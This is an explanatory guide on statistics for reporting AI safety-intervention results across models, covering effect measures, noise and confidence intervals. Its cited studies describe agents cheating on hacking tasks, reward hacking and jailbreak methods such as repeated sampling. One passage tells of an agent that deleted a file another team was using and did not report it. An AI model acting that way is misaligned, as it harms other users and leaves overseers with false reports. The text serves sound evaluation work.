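# How to report safety gains across AI models whose baselines differ

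## What a multi-model safety result consists of

A safety intervention is a change meant to make an AI model misbehave less often, such as an extra sentence in its instructions or a filter on its answers. To test one, researchers count how often a model behaves unsafely on a set of test cases, apply the intervention and count again. Many studies do this on a dozen models or more, because a prompt that helps with one company's model may do nothing for another's. Such a study produces two numbers for each model, but readers usually want a single number for how much safer the intervention makes models in general.

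To get from the pairs to one number, researchers have to choose how to express the change within each model and how to average across models. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% can be expressed as 20 percentage points or as a quarter of the starting rate. These choices matter little if every model starts from about the same rate, but if some models misbehave in most test cases and others almost never do, researchers could report a reduction of 17% or of 50% from the same data.

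### The parts of a result

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether instructions can stop AI agents from cheating on hacking exercises, for instance by looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. The models were 22 frontier systems, and the test cases were 23 tasks that an agent passes by submitting a hidden string. The intervention was either a plain instruction to solve the task legitimately or a harsher one that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Each model also did the tasks without either instruction.

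A model's *unsafe rate* is the share of test cases in which it behaves unsafely, and its *baseline* is its unsafe rate without the intervention. When the test cases are attacks (attempts to get a model to do something it should refuse), researchers call the unsafe rate the *attack success rate*.

"Share of test cases" can mean different things because studies use different denominators. In the runs without an anti-cheating instruction, Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of all passes. Agents passed 41.5% of the tasks and solved 26.1% honestly, so they passed by cheating in about 15% of all runs. The study also reports a "cheat propensity" of 33.0%, which is presumably higher than 15% because it includes agents that cheated and still failed. A summary could call any of these "the cheating rate". Kouremetis compares the 37.1% with two earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and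 3.4% of successful runs, respectively. Only the 3.4% has the same denominator as the 37.1%. Cheating is far more common than those audits suggested whichever denominator is used, but the choice affects the size of the gap.

The *judge* labels each answer safe or unsafe. It is usually a language model, but it can also be a person or a set of fixed rules. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used rules that scan the log of each run for forbidden steps, such as opening files meant only for the grader. (Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the test instead of doing the task.) Changing the judge can change the result greatly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares two judges on DeepInception, an attack that hides a harmful request inside a story. A classifier trained for judging found no successes in 150 attempts, while a judge built on the language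 model Qwen3 found 56. For attacks in rarely used languages, success rates were 50% to 80% under the classifier and at most 6% under the Qwen3 judge, so neither judge is consistently stricter. In *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that use outside tools, a language-model judge gave a higher success rate than fixed rules on the same six attacks for all four models. A before-and-after test therefore needs to use the same judge both times, and a report of it needs to name the judge.

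The last part is the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run or in sampling a model's answers. A model may answer the same question differently under another seed. The 1,518 runs in *Every Model Cheats* equal 22 models times 23 tasks times three prompts, so each combination was run once. Each model's rate under a given prompt therefore comes from 23 runs, and it would change by more than four percentage points if one run had the opposite outcome.

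### How far baselines spread

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, shows how widely current models differ. One of its benchmarks, which covers 20 models, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. At the other end of the range, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Gemini 3.8 Flash rate is almost eighty times that of GPT-6.2 Astra. In one case of cheating, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

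These figures are percentages of runs. Faisal's article describes them as percentages of scenarios, but the low ones cannot be, since 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of a scenario. The rates are less exact than one decimal place suggests. Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%.

A baseline describes how a model performs on a particular test. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest that Gray Swan tested on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, but several of them cheat more than their rivals. A baseline also depends on the test's difficulty. Thaman tested 13 models, and their reward-hacking rates on standard tasks ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the same tasks, every model's rate rose, and the range was 1.2%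 to 22.3%.

Suppose a new prompt halved cheating in every model on Gray Swan's list. It would take 0.4 points off GPT-6.2 Astra and 31.4 points off Gemini 3.8 Flash. An average of the point reductions would depend almost entirely on the models that cheat most, while an average of the relative reductions would weight both models equally.

### One table, five headlines

In an invented example, a team tests an intervention on models A to E, with 500 cases per model before the intervention and 500 after.

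| Model | Baseline | With intervention | Absolute reduction | Risk ratio | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% (400 cases) | 60% (300) | 20 points | 0.75 | 25% |
| B | 40% (200) | 20% (100) | 20 points | 0.50 | 50% |
| C | 10% (50) | 4% (20) | 6 points | 0.40 | 60% |
| D | 2% (10) | 1% (5) | 1 point | 0.50 | 50% |
| E | 1% (5) | 2% (10) | −1 point | 2.00 | −100% |

The *absolute reduction* is the baseline minus the rate with the intervention, in percentage points. The *risk ratio* is the rate with the intervention divided by the baseline, so 0.75 means that three quarters of the unsafe behaviour remains. The *relative reduction* is one minus the risk ratio, as a percentage. It is negative for model E, whose unsafe rate doubled. Such increases also occur in real studies. Kouremetis found that cheat propensity fell from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more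 with the anti-cheating prompt than without it.

The team could summarise its table in any of these ways:

- **A mean fall of 9.2 points.** Add the five absolute reductions and divide by five.
- **A mean relative reduction of 17%.** Average the last column, with E's −100% included.
- **A reduction of 32%, from the geometric mean of the risk ratios.** Multiply the five ratios, which gives 0.15, take the fifth root, which is 0.68, and subtract it from one.
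- **A reduction of 35% in the average rate.** Average the baselines (26.6%) and the rates with the intervention (17.4%), then work out the relative reduction between the two averages.
- **A median relative reduction of 50%.** Put the five relative reductions in order and take the middle one.

All of these are correct. The 9.2 points and the 35% come from the same two averages, since 9.2 is 35% of 26.6. The 17% is so low largely because of model E, which gave just five more unsafe answers out of 500. Without E, the mean relative reduction would be 46%. The median would still be 50% if E's rate had gone up tenfold. A reader who saw "cuts unsafe behaviour by 17%" and "typically halves unsafe behaviour" in different places would have no reason to suspect that both described the same 5,000 test results.

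### When two rates can be compared

The five headlines differ because they estimate different quantities. Statisticians call the quantity that a reported number should estimate its *estimand*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to attack success rates. It treats an observed success rate as only evidence about an underlying probability. To define that probability, a researcher has to state what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test cases represent, what conditions the attacker works under, and how several tries at one request combine into a single verdict.

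They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The estimands must be comparable (*conceptual coherence*), and the observed rates must be valid measurements of those estimands (*measurement validity*). Their example of incoherence is comparing survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. Nobody would accept the new treatment as better because more patients survived in that comparison, however large the trial.

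Comparisons of this kind appear in research on jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings under which a model samples its answers. Its inventors reported 89% success, against 31% for an older attack called GCG. But for each harmful request they drew 392 answers with their own attack and picked the most promising, while they drew a single answer with GCG. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack, 50 times each at a very random sampling setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The judges in the two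 studies were not identical, so the five-point gap means little, but repeated sampling evidently accounts for much of the attacks' apparent strength.

The rule for combining tries can also lower a success rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026) explicitly includes the number of repeat trials an attack must pass in its definition of the success rate, and shows that the rate can drop sharply as this number goes from one to ten, with no change in the attack. With ten tries, a request that works half the time would count as a success 99.9% of the time if it had to work at least once, and 0.1% of the time if it had to work on every try. Gray Swan avoids this ambiguity on its chemical-misuse benchmark by labelling the figure as the chance of a break within one attempt.

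Measurement validity can fail even when the estimands match, because the test cases or the judge may be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published set and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. On such a set, a high baseline partly measures a model's willingness to answer ordinary questions, and an intervention that made the model refuse them would count as a safety gain. Their example of a flawed judge has two systems that each misbehave in half of the cases. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

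Both conditions also apply when testing an intervention. Within one model, a team can keep the estimands comparable by using the same cases, sampling and judge before and after the intervention. Validity is harder to ensure, because an intervention that changes how a model phrases its answers may also change how often the judge gets them wrong. When the team combines results across models, the estimand must also specify which models the summary applies to and how much weight each one gets.

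Published summaries can omit some of this information. Thaman reports that making the test environment harder to exploit cut reward hacking from 6.5% to 0.8%, a fall of 5.7 points or 87.7%, and describes the figures as averages across all models and tasks. This is the same kind of summary as the 35% in the five-model example, and giving both points and percent is better than giving only one. But the 13 rates in Thaman's main results average 4.6%, and the 13 rates on the harder tasks average 9.2%. The 6.5% baseline lies between these averages, so it and the 87.7% reduction probably describe some mixture of runs.

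## Choosing how to express the change in one model

Before averaging over models, a team has to turn each model's two rates into one number. Let p₀ be the baseline unsafe rate and p₁ the unsafe rate with the intervention, both as fractions, so 80% is 0.8. There are four common ways to compare them.

| Measure | Formula | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | p₀ − p₁ | How many fewer cases in every 100 end in unsafe behaviour, when written in points |
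| Relative reduction | 1 − p₁/p₀ | The share of the unsafe behaviour that disappears |
| Ratio of safe rates | (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) | How many times as common safe behaviour becomes |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀/(1 − p₀)] | The factor by which the odds of unsafe behaviour change |

In medical statistics, the fraction p₁/p₀ is called the risk ratio, the difference between the two rates is the risk difference, and the ratio of safe rates is the survival ratio. The odds ratio compares odds, which are the number of unsafe answers for every safe one. Model A starts with 400 unsafe answers and 100 safe ones, so its odds are 4. It ends with 300 unsafe and 200 safe, so its odds are 1.5. Its odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 4, or 0.375. Medical statisticians have argued about these measures since the 1950s.

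| Model | Unsafe rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Ratio of safe rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% → 60% | 20 points | 25% | 2.00 | 0.375 |
| B | 40% → 20% | 20 points | 50% | 1.33 | 0.375 |
| C | 10% → 4% | 6 points | 60% | 1.07 | 0.375 |
| D | 2% → 1% | 1 point | 50% | 1.01 | 0.495 |
| E | 1% → 2% | −1 point | −100% | 0.99 | 2.02 |

Models A, B and C share an odds ratio of 0.375, so a researcher who compares odds ratios would report that the intervention is equally effective on all three. A researcher who compares percentage-point changes would find that C gains less than a third as much as A, and one who compares relative reductions would find that C gains the most.

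Whether an effect varies between models therefore depends on the measure. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give an example from trials of drugs that lower blood pressure. The drugs cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40% both in patients whose risk started at 20% and in patients whose risk started at 1.5%. The reduction was 8 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 percentage points in the second.

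### Carrying a result to a new baseline

Suppose a team has tested only model B, and someone wants to know what the intervention would do to a new model with a baseline of 60%. To make a prediction, they have to assume that one of the measures will come out the same as it did for B. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2022), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, set out the calculation for each measure:

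- With the same absolute reduction, the unsafe rate falls by 20 points to 40%.
- With the same relative reduction, it halves to 30%.
- With the same ratio of safe rates, the safe rate rises from 40% to 53%, which leaves 47% unsafe.
- With the same odds ratio, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5625. Odds of 0.5625 correspond to a rate of 0.5625/1.5625, or 36%.

The predictions range from 30% to 47%, all from one test of one model. At more extreme baselines they disagree more.

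| Measure kept as in B | Baseline 90% | Baseline 60% | Baseline 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction (20 points) | 70% | 40% | −10% |
| Relative reduction (50%) | 45% | 30% | 5% |
| Ratio of safe rates (1.33) | 87% | 47% | −20% |
| Odds ratio (0.375) | 77% | 36% | 4% |

If the relative reduction is constant, the fall in points is proportional to the baseline, so the worst models gain most. If the ratio of safe rates is constant, the fall is proportional to the safe rate, so the best models gain most. A constant odds ratio produces the largest fall in the middle. With an odds ratio of 0.375, the largest fall is 24 points, from a baseline of about 62%. A and B both fall by 20 points because their baselines lie on either side of that peak. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, derived a similar curve from models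 of how drugs act, in which patients at moderate risk gain most. They also point out that doctors had assumed constant relative risks or constant odds ratios on purely empirical grounds.

The negative rates in the table are impossible. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, warn of the same problem in medicine, where a treatment that lowers risk by 10 percentage points would take a patient's risk from 7% to −3%. The risk ratio can produce an impossible rate only when an intervention does harm. For example, applying Model E's risk ratio of 2 to a baseline of 80% gives an unsafe answer rate of 160%. The odds ratio never produces an impossible rate.

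When baselines differ as much as they do on Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, these limits mean that an intervention with a sizeable effect on the worst models cannot produce the same absolute reduction, or the same ratio of safe rates, for every model. The safest model there cheats in 0.8% of runs, so a constant absolute reduction could be at most 0.8 percentage points. A constant ratio of safe rates could be at most 1.008, which would take only 0.3 points off the rate of the model that cheats in 62.8% of runs.

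A constant relative reduction and a constant odds ratio both remain possible, and they are hard to tell apart at low baselines. Based on B, a model that starts at 10% would fall to 5% under a constant relative reduction and to 4% under a constant odds ratio. A model that starts at 90% would fall to 45% and 77%, respectively.

### Counting unsafe answers or safe ones

The intervention doubles model A's safe rate, from 20% to 40%, and raises model D's by only 1%, from 98% to 99%. But D improves more if we count unsafe answers, which fall by half for D and by a quarter for A. Someone who wanted the intervention to look good could report the change in safe answers for A and in unsafe answers for D, and both figures would be correct.

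The absolute reduction and the odds ratio do not have this problem. If the team counts safe answers instead, the absolute reduction only changes sign, and an odds ratio of 0.375 becomes its reciprocal, 2.67. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) contrasts this with relative risks, which can lead to opposite conclusions depending on which outcome is counted. It cites work by Scanlan on cases such as vaccination, where an improvement for everyone narrowed the gap between groups by one relative risk and widened it by the other. The same happens with models A and D. A's unsafe rate is 40 times D's before the intervention and 60 times D's afterwards, so the gap appears to grow. But D's safe rate is 4.9 times A's before and 2.5 times A's afterwards, so the gap appears to shrink.

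In a chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine, Higgins and colleagues say that switching which outcome is counted can change the estimated effect, its statistical significance and its consistency across studies. They advise researchers to choose the outcome before analysing the data and, as a rule of thumb, to count the less common one. This rule doesn't give one choice for all five models, because the less common outcome is safe answers for A but unsafe answers for the other four.

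### Sheps's rule

*Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2023) traces a more principled answer to Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician who published it in 1958. Sheps proposed dividing by the number of people whom the intervention could have affected. A polio vaccine can help only those who would otherwise get polio. If it never causes polio, everyone who falls ill after vaccination would have fallen ill anyway, so the relative reduction in cases is exactly the share of would-be cases that the vaccine prevents. The relative increase in healthy people doesn't measure this share, because most of them were never going to get polio. Smoking can kill only people who would otherwise have lived, so the natural measure of its harm is the share of would-be survivors who die. Sheps therefore recommended the risk ratio for interventions that reduce a bad outcome and the survival ratio for those that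 increase it.

*The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson, 2018) illustrates the second half of the rule with a drug that raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3%. For a population with a baseline of 10%, a constant risk ratio predicts a new risk of 15%, a constant odds ratio 14.4%, a constant risk difference 11% and a constant survival ratio 10.9%. In the trial, the drug harmed about 1% of the people who would otherwise have escaped the side effect. The 15% prediction is right only if the drug harms 5.6% of such people in the new population, just because more people there would have the side effect anyway.

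Under Sheps's rule, the team would count unsafe answers for models A to D and safe answers for E, whose safe rate fell from 99% to 98%. The intervention turned about 1% of E's safe answers into unsafe ones. That is a more sensible description of a change of five answers in 500 than a relative reduction of −100%. Huitfeldt and colleagues describe a version by Baker and Jackson that puts benefit and harm on one scale from −1 to 1, with negative numbers for benefit. Models A to E score −0.25, −0.50, −0.60, −0.50 and +0.01 on this scale.

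The scale has a drawback at low baselines, where chance alone can decide the direction of the change. Suppose the intervention has no effect on a model with five unsafe answers in 500. The model scores −0.20 if the second count happens to be four and +0.002 if it happens to be six. An average over many such models would therefore show a false benefit.

Huitfeldt and colleagues also describe a mechanism that would keep Sheps's preferred ratio constant. Penicillin can prevent rheumatic fever in people with a streptococcal throat infection, but suppose it works only on certain strains of the bacterium. If a share s of patients carry such a strain, the drug prevents a share s of the cases that would have occurred, and p₁ = p₀ × (1 − s). The risk ratio is then 1 − s whatever the baseline. This requires that the drug never causes rheumatic fever, that a patient's strain is unrelated to their baseline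 risk, and that s is the same in both populations. Huitfeldt and colleagues call such assumptions strong, expect them not to hold exactly in practice, and suggest using the mechanism as a default and looking for departures from it.

The survival ratio would stay constant for a beneficial drug under a different mechanism, in which some patients were certain to get rheumatic fever unless they took penicillin, no matter what their immune systems did. Huitfeldt and colleagues find this implausible because our ancestors had no penicillin, so natural selection would have acted strongly against any trait that caused harm without it.

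### The case for the odds ratio

In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi and colleagues (2020) recommend that researchers replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio, which readers would then convert into a predicted risk at the baseline that interests them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) restates the main argument that the odds ratio is "portable". The same odds ratio can hold across studies with very different baselines, but the same risk ratio cannot, because no risk can exceed 100%.

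*Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta-analysis* (Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya, 2019) shows how this limit interferes with statistical models. In one calculation, the treatment has no effect on average, but the true log risk ratio varies between studies with a standard deviation of 1. For a study with a baseline risk of 30%, the model then gives an 11% chance that the risk under treatment exceeds 100%.

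The limit matters less when a safety intervention works. Applying a risk ratio below 1 to any baseline gives a rate between 0% and 100%, so the argument from portability is strong mainly when some models get worse.

The odds ratio also has two well-known disadvantages. One is that people misread it as a risk ratio. It is always further from 1 than the risk ratio, and the two are close only when both rates are low, below roughly 10%. A reader who misread model A's odds ratio of 0.375 this way would think the intervention had removed 62.5% of its unsafe behaviour, when it removed 25%. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives the example of a study of rapid testing and antibiotic use in which 78% of the comparison group received antibiotics. The odds ratio was 0.50, which looks as if antibiotic use was halved, but the risk ratio was 0.82. Higgins and colleagues describe this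 mistake as quite common in both individual studies and systematic reviews.

The other disadvantage of the odds ratio is that it is *non-collapsible*, which means that its value for a whole group is not always a weighted average of its values for the subgroups. Suppose a test set contains 500 subtle attacks and 500 crude ones, and a model's rates on them equal those of models A and C.

| Cases | Unsafe rate | Absolute reduction | Risk ratio | Ratio of safe rates | Odds ratio |
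|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 subtle attacks | 80% → 60% | 20 points | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.375 |
| 500 crude attacks | 10% → 4% | 6 points | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.375 |
| All 1,000 | 45% → 32% | 13 points | 0.71 | 1.24 | 0.575 |

The overall absolute reduction is the plain average of 20 and 6. The overall risk ratio is an average of 0.75 and 0.40, weighted by the 400 and 50 unsafe answers at baseline. But the overall odds ratio is 0.575, even though the odds ratio for each kind of attack is 0.375. Colnet and colleagues show the same discrepancy in an invented trial, where the odds ratio is 0.167 for women, 0.166 for men and 0.26 overall. The treated and untreated groups have the same mix of men and women, so the discrepancy comes entirely from the arithmetic of odds.

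Huitfeldt and colleagues use non-collapsibility to argue that no mechanism like the penicillin one could keep the odds ratio constant. Suppose the odds ratio depended only on the share of people who respond to a treatment. If two populations with the same share were merged, the merged population would also have that share, so all three would have the same odds ratio. But merging populations with different baselines changes the odds ratio unless the treatment does nothing. They caution against drawing very general conclusions from such a simple argument, which does not rule out a constant odds ratio that arises in some other way.

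### Which measure varies least in medicine

The dispute is partly empirical, and we can check how much each measure varies in thousands of medical *meta-analyses* (statistical combinations of several studies of one treatment). Deeks (2002), in *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis*, compared the measures across 551 systematic reviews. Risk ratios and odds ratios were on average more consistent between trials than risk differences, and neither ratio was better than the other. Deeks used a second sample of 114 meta-analyses to address Sheps's question of what to count. For treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome, the absolute benefits were largest in the trials with the highest baselines, as we would expect if the risk ratio of the bad outcome is constant.

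Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, repeated the comparison of risk differences, risk ratios and odds ratios on a much larger scale. They used each measure to re-analyse all 64,929 meta-analyses in the Cochrane reviews available online from 2003 to the start of 2020, excluding withdrawn reviews. They compared the measures mainly by I², the percentage of the variation between studies that reflects real differences rather than sampling error.

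With a standard estimation method, I² was zero in about 56% of the meta-analyses with either ratio and in 48% with risk differences. I² was more than one percentage point higher for the risk difference than for the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and the reverse was true in 10% to 15%. In a statistical test, variation was significant for risk differences but not for ratios in about 10% of cases, and for ratios but not for risk differences in about 1%. Because meta-analyses from one review can overlap, the authors repeated the comparison using only the largest from each review, 3,125 in total, and found the same overall pattern.

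Zhao and colleagues offer this as supporting evidence rather than proof. I² is unreliable when there are few studies or few events, and it rises with sample size even if the true variation stays the same. They also cite an objection that tests for variation reject constant risk differences more readily than constant odds ratios, which could explain part of the gap. The two ratios may have nearly tied partly because many of the treatments were for uncommon outcomes, where the ratios are almost equal.

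Colnet and colleagues argue that the risk difference is the easiest measure to generalise, and the apparent conflict with these findings comes from a difference in procedure. They estimate the effect in each subgroup and then reweight the subgroups to match the new population's mix, rather than carrying over one overall figure. In the table of attacks above, if a new test set had 10% subtle attacks and 90% crude ones, the absolute reduction would be 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4 points. The same calculation for the risk ratio also requires the baseline on each kind of attack.

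This works only if the reduction within each subgroup carries over, and Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette to show how that can fail. Each player has a one-in-six chance of dying from the game, on top of any other risk. For people with a 10% risk of dying from other causes during the study, the game raises the risk by 15 points. For people with a 70% risk, it adds only 5 points, since most of them would have died anyway. The survival ratio is 5/6 for both groups, as Sheps's rule would suggest.

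In Cochrane's current guidance, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) advise combining studies with risk ratios or odds ratios, then translating the result into absolute terms for a stated baseline. They advise against choosing the measure that varies least in the data, because doing so can make the combined estimate look more precise than it is. They suggest checking whether the conclusion changes under another measure.

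*A sensitivity analysis framework for the treatment effect measure* (Jackson, Baker and Bowden, 2012) builds a continuous family of measures for that purpose, ranging from the odds ratio to the risk difference. In nine trials of diuretics against pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, the treatment looked beneficial across almost the whole family, though the result was only borderline significant at the risk-difference end. In 21 studies of a heart operation, there were only 20 strokes, so the data were compatible with a wide range of odds ratios, but the risk difference was clearly small. Tests on very safe models will often also show a small change in percentage points and a very uncertain relative change.

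### What could keep a measure constant across language models

An output filter can work much like the penicillin mechanism. If a filter blocks 60% of each model's unsafe answers and never makes a safe answer unsafe, it cuts every model's unsafe rate by 60%. A change to a test environment that removed 60% of the opportunities to cheat would likewise cut every model's cheating rate by 60%, as long as each model's cheating was spread evenly over all the opportunities and no model switched to the ones that remained.

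Either condition could fail. The safest models may misbehave mainly in subtle ways that a filter misses, so the filter's relative reduction would be smaller for them. An instruction might produce a larger relative reduction for the safest models if their few lapses came from unclear rules that the instruction clarified. Instructions may also increase misbehavior. With so few runs per model, some of the increases in cheating that Kouremetis found could be due to chance, but if any are real, the anti-cheating prompt does not simply block a fixed share of cheating.

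The way language models choose words could keep the odds ratio constant. A model assigns scores to its possible next words and converts the scores into probabilities. If its behaviour depended on a single choice between complying and refusing, the odds of complying would depend only on the gap between the scores for those two options. Training that shifted this gap by 0.98 in favour of refusal would multiply the odds of complying by 0.375 in every case.

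Even then, the odds ratio for a whole test set would differ between models, because of non-collapsibility. Suppose one model has a 45% chance of complying with each attack, while another complies with subtle attacks 80% of the time and crude ones 10% of the time, which also averages 45%. The same shift would take the first model to 23% and the second to 32%. Under this mechanism, the odds ratio would be constant for individual attacks, so researchers would have to run each attack many times to test for it.

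The ratio of safe rates might be constant if an intervention supplied missing information. For example, a test might include off-limits files that no agent could recognise as off limits without being told. Huitfeldt and colleagues find this kind of mechanism implausible in biology, but it is easier to imagine here, and their evolutionary argument against it does not apply to software. A constant absolute reduction would require the intervention to fix the same number of cases for every model, perhaps by repairing a few faulty test cases that all of them fail. But both explanations are subject to the limits described earlier. If one model misbehaves in only 0.8% of runs, there cannot be many cases that every model fails.

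Evidence that one of these measures is constant would have to come from the results of individual models, not from averages. Kouremetis reports that average cheat propensity fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. This is a relative reduction of 74% or an odds ratio of 0.19, and either figure could hide large differences between models. Models with high baselines are the most informative. With 500 cases and a baseline of 10%, extrapolating from model B's result gives 25 unsafe answers if the relative reduction is constant and 20 if the odds ratio is constant, a difference that chance could easily produce. With a baseline of 90%, the predictions are 225 and 386.

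Without such data, a team has some reason to prefer the relative reduction if its intervention works like a filter, but much less if it works by instruction or training. Either way, the team can publish p₀ and p₁ for every model so readers can calculate all four measures.

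## Measuring sampling and seed noise

The unsafe rate a team publishes for a model would differ slightly if the team repeated the test. Model E's rate doubled when its unsafe answers rose from 5 in 500 to 10, and a repeat could easily show no increase. To judge how much of a change could be chance, the team has to identify what could vary between repeats.

### Three sources of noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two kinds of noise in a test of one model. *Data noise* comes from the choice of test cases, since another equally good set of attacks might include more that succeed. *Prediction noise* comes from the random sampling of answers. If the intervention changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training seed is a third source of noise, because training again with another seed produces a different model whose unsafe rate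 may differ.

Suppose a team trains a model R times and collects K answers from each version to the same N cases. The variance of the average unsafe rate is then roughly

T/R + D/N + P/(N × K × R)

Here T is the variance of the true unsafe rate between training runs. D is the variance between cases in the chance of an unsafe answer, and P is the average variance of a single answer to a fixed case. The last two terms follow Wang's decomposition. The formula does not account for training runs that fail on different cases.

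| Source of noise | More test cases | More answers per case | More training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases | Reduce it | No effect | No effect |
| Sampling of answers | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Training seed | No effect | No effect | Reduce it |

Adding more cases reduces sampling noise because each answer is a separate draw, so lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out. It doesn't reduce training noise, because one seed affects the answers to many cases together.

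Extra answers per attack reduce noise more for some models than for others. The previous section compared a model that complies with each attack 45% of the time with one that complies with subtle attacks 80% of the time and crude ones 10% of the time. Suppose each model gives one answer to each of 500 attacks, drawn at random from an equal mix of the two kinds. Both models' rates then have a standard error of 2.2 points. (The standard error is the standard deviation the rate would have over many repeats of the test. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either way.) With ten answers per attack, the first model's standard error falls to 0.7 points, but the second's falls only to 1.6, because most of what remains is data noise. For a fixed total number of answers, new cases always reduce the standard error at least as much as repeats of old ones, so repeats make sense mainly when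 cases are scarce or expensive to write.

Some teams rerun a test several times and report the spread of the scores as their error bar. Wang objects that this captures only prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same cases, because every rerun uses the same cases. That is enough if those cases are the only ones that matter, as in a driving-theory exam with published questions. But a safety team usually wants to know how a model handles attacks outside the test set.

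*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which introduced many of these methods to language-model testing, advises against lowering the *temperature* to reduce prediction noise. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Suppose the chance of an unsafe answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the cases. At temperature zero, the model always gives the likelier answer, so each case is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe. This removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between cases, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated answers can't reduce it. At the original temperature, two answers per case would cut the total variance by a third, and four would cut it by half. Wang found a similar tradeoff on a coding test, where prediction noise was larger at a high temperature and data noise was larger at a low one, with about the same total.

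### Intervals for the five models

Suppose first that the team used different cases before and after the intervention, so the two arms of the test are independent. If a of n answers were unsafe before the intervention and b of n were unsafe after it, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/n). For model A this is √(1/400 − 1/500 + 1/300 − 1/500), or 0.043. The team adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the logarithm of the risk ratio, 0.75, and exponentiates the results to get a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.82.

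| Model | Unsafe answers | Absolute reduction (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 → 300 | 20 points (14.5 to 25.5) | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.82) |
| B | 200 → 100 | 20 points (14.5 to 25.5) | 0.50 (0.41 to 0.61) |
| C | 50 → 20 | 6 points (2.9 to 9.1) | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.66) |
| D | 10 → 5 | 1 point (−0.5 to 2.5) | 0.50 (0.17 to 1.45) |
| E | 5 → 10 | −1 point (−2.5 to 0.5) | 2.00 (0.69 to 5.81) |

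B and D have the same risk ratio, but the estimate for D is much less certain. D's data are compatible with anything from an 83% reduction in unsafe behaviour to a 45% increase. However, we know D's change in percentage points more precisely than A's, because a model that almost never misbehaves has little room to change.

E has the most striking risk ratio, but a true value of 0.75 would be consistent with the results for A, D and E. B and C provide better evidence that the intervention's relative effect varies across models, because their intervals lie entirely below A's. An average that weights all five risk ratios equally gives a lot of influence to the two least certain estimates.

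Miller gives a formula for the number of cases a test needs. A team needs about 80 cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting A's fall from 80% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 2,300 in each arm to have the same chance of detecting D's fall from 2% to 1%.

### Using the same cases before and after

Most teams run the same cases before and after the intervention, and Miller recommends analysing the difference case by case. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, but this affects the before and after scores in the same way, so much of the data noise cancels in the difference.

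With one answer per case in each arm, all the information about the difference comes from the cases where the verdict changed. Let b now be the number of cases that went from unsafe to safe and c the number that went from safe to unsafe. The absolute reduction is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. For model A, b − c must be 100, which is true of many pairs of b and c.

| Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Absolute reduction (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
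|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 60 | 20 points (14.5 to 25.5) | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.82) |
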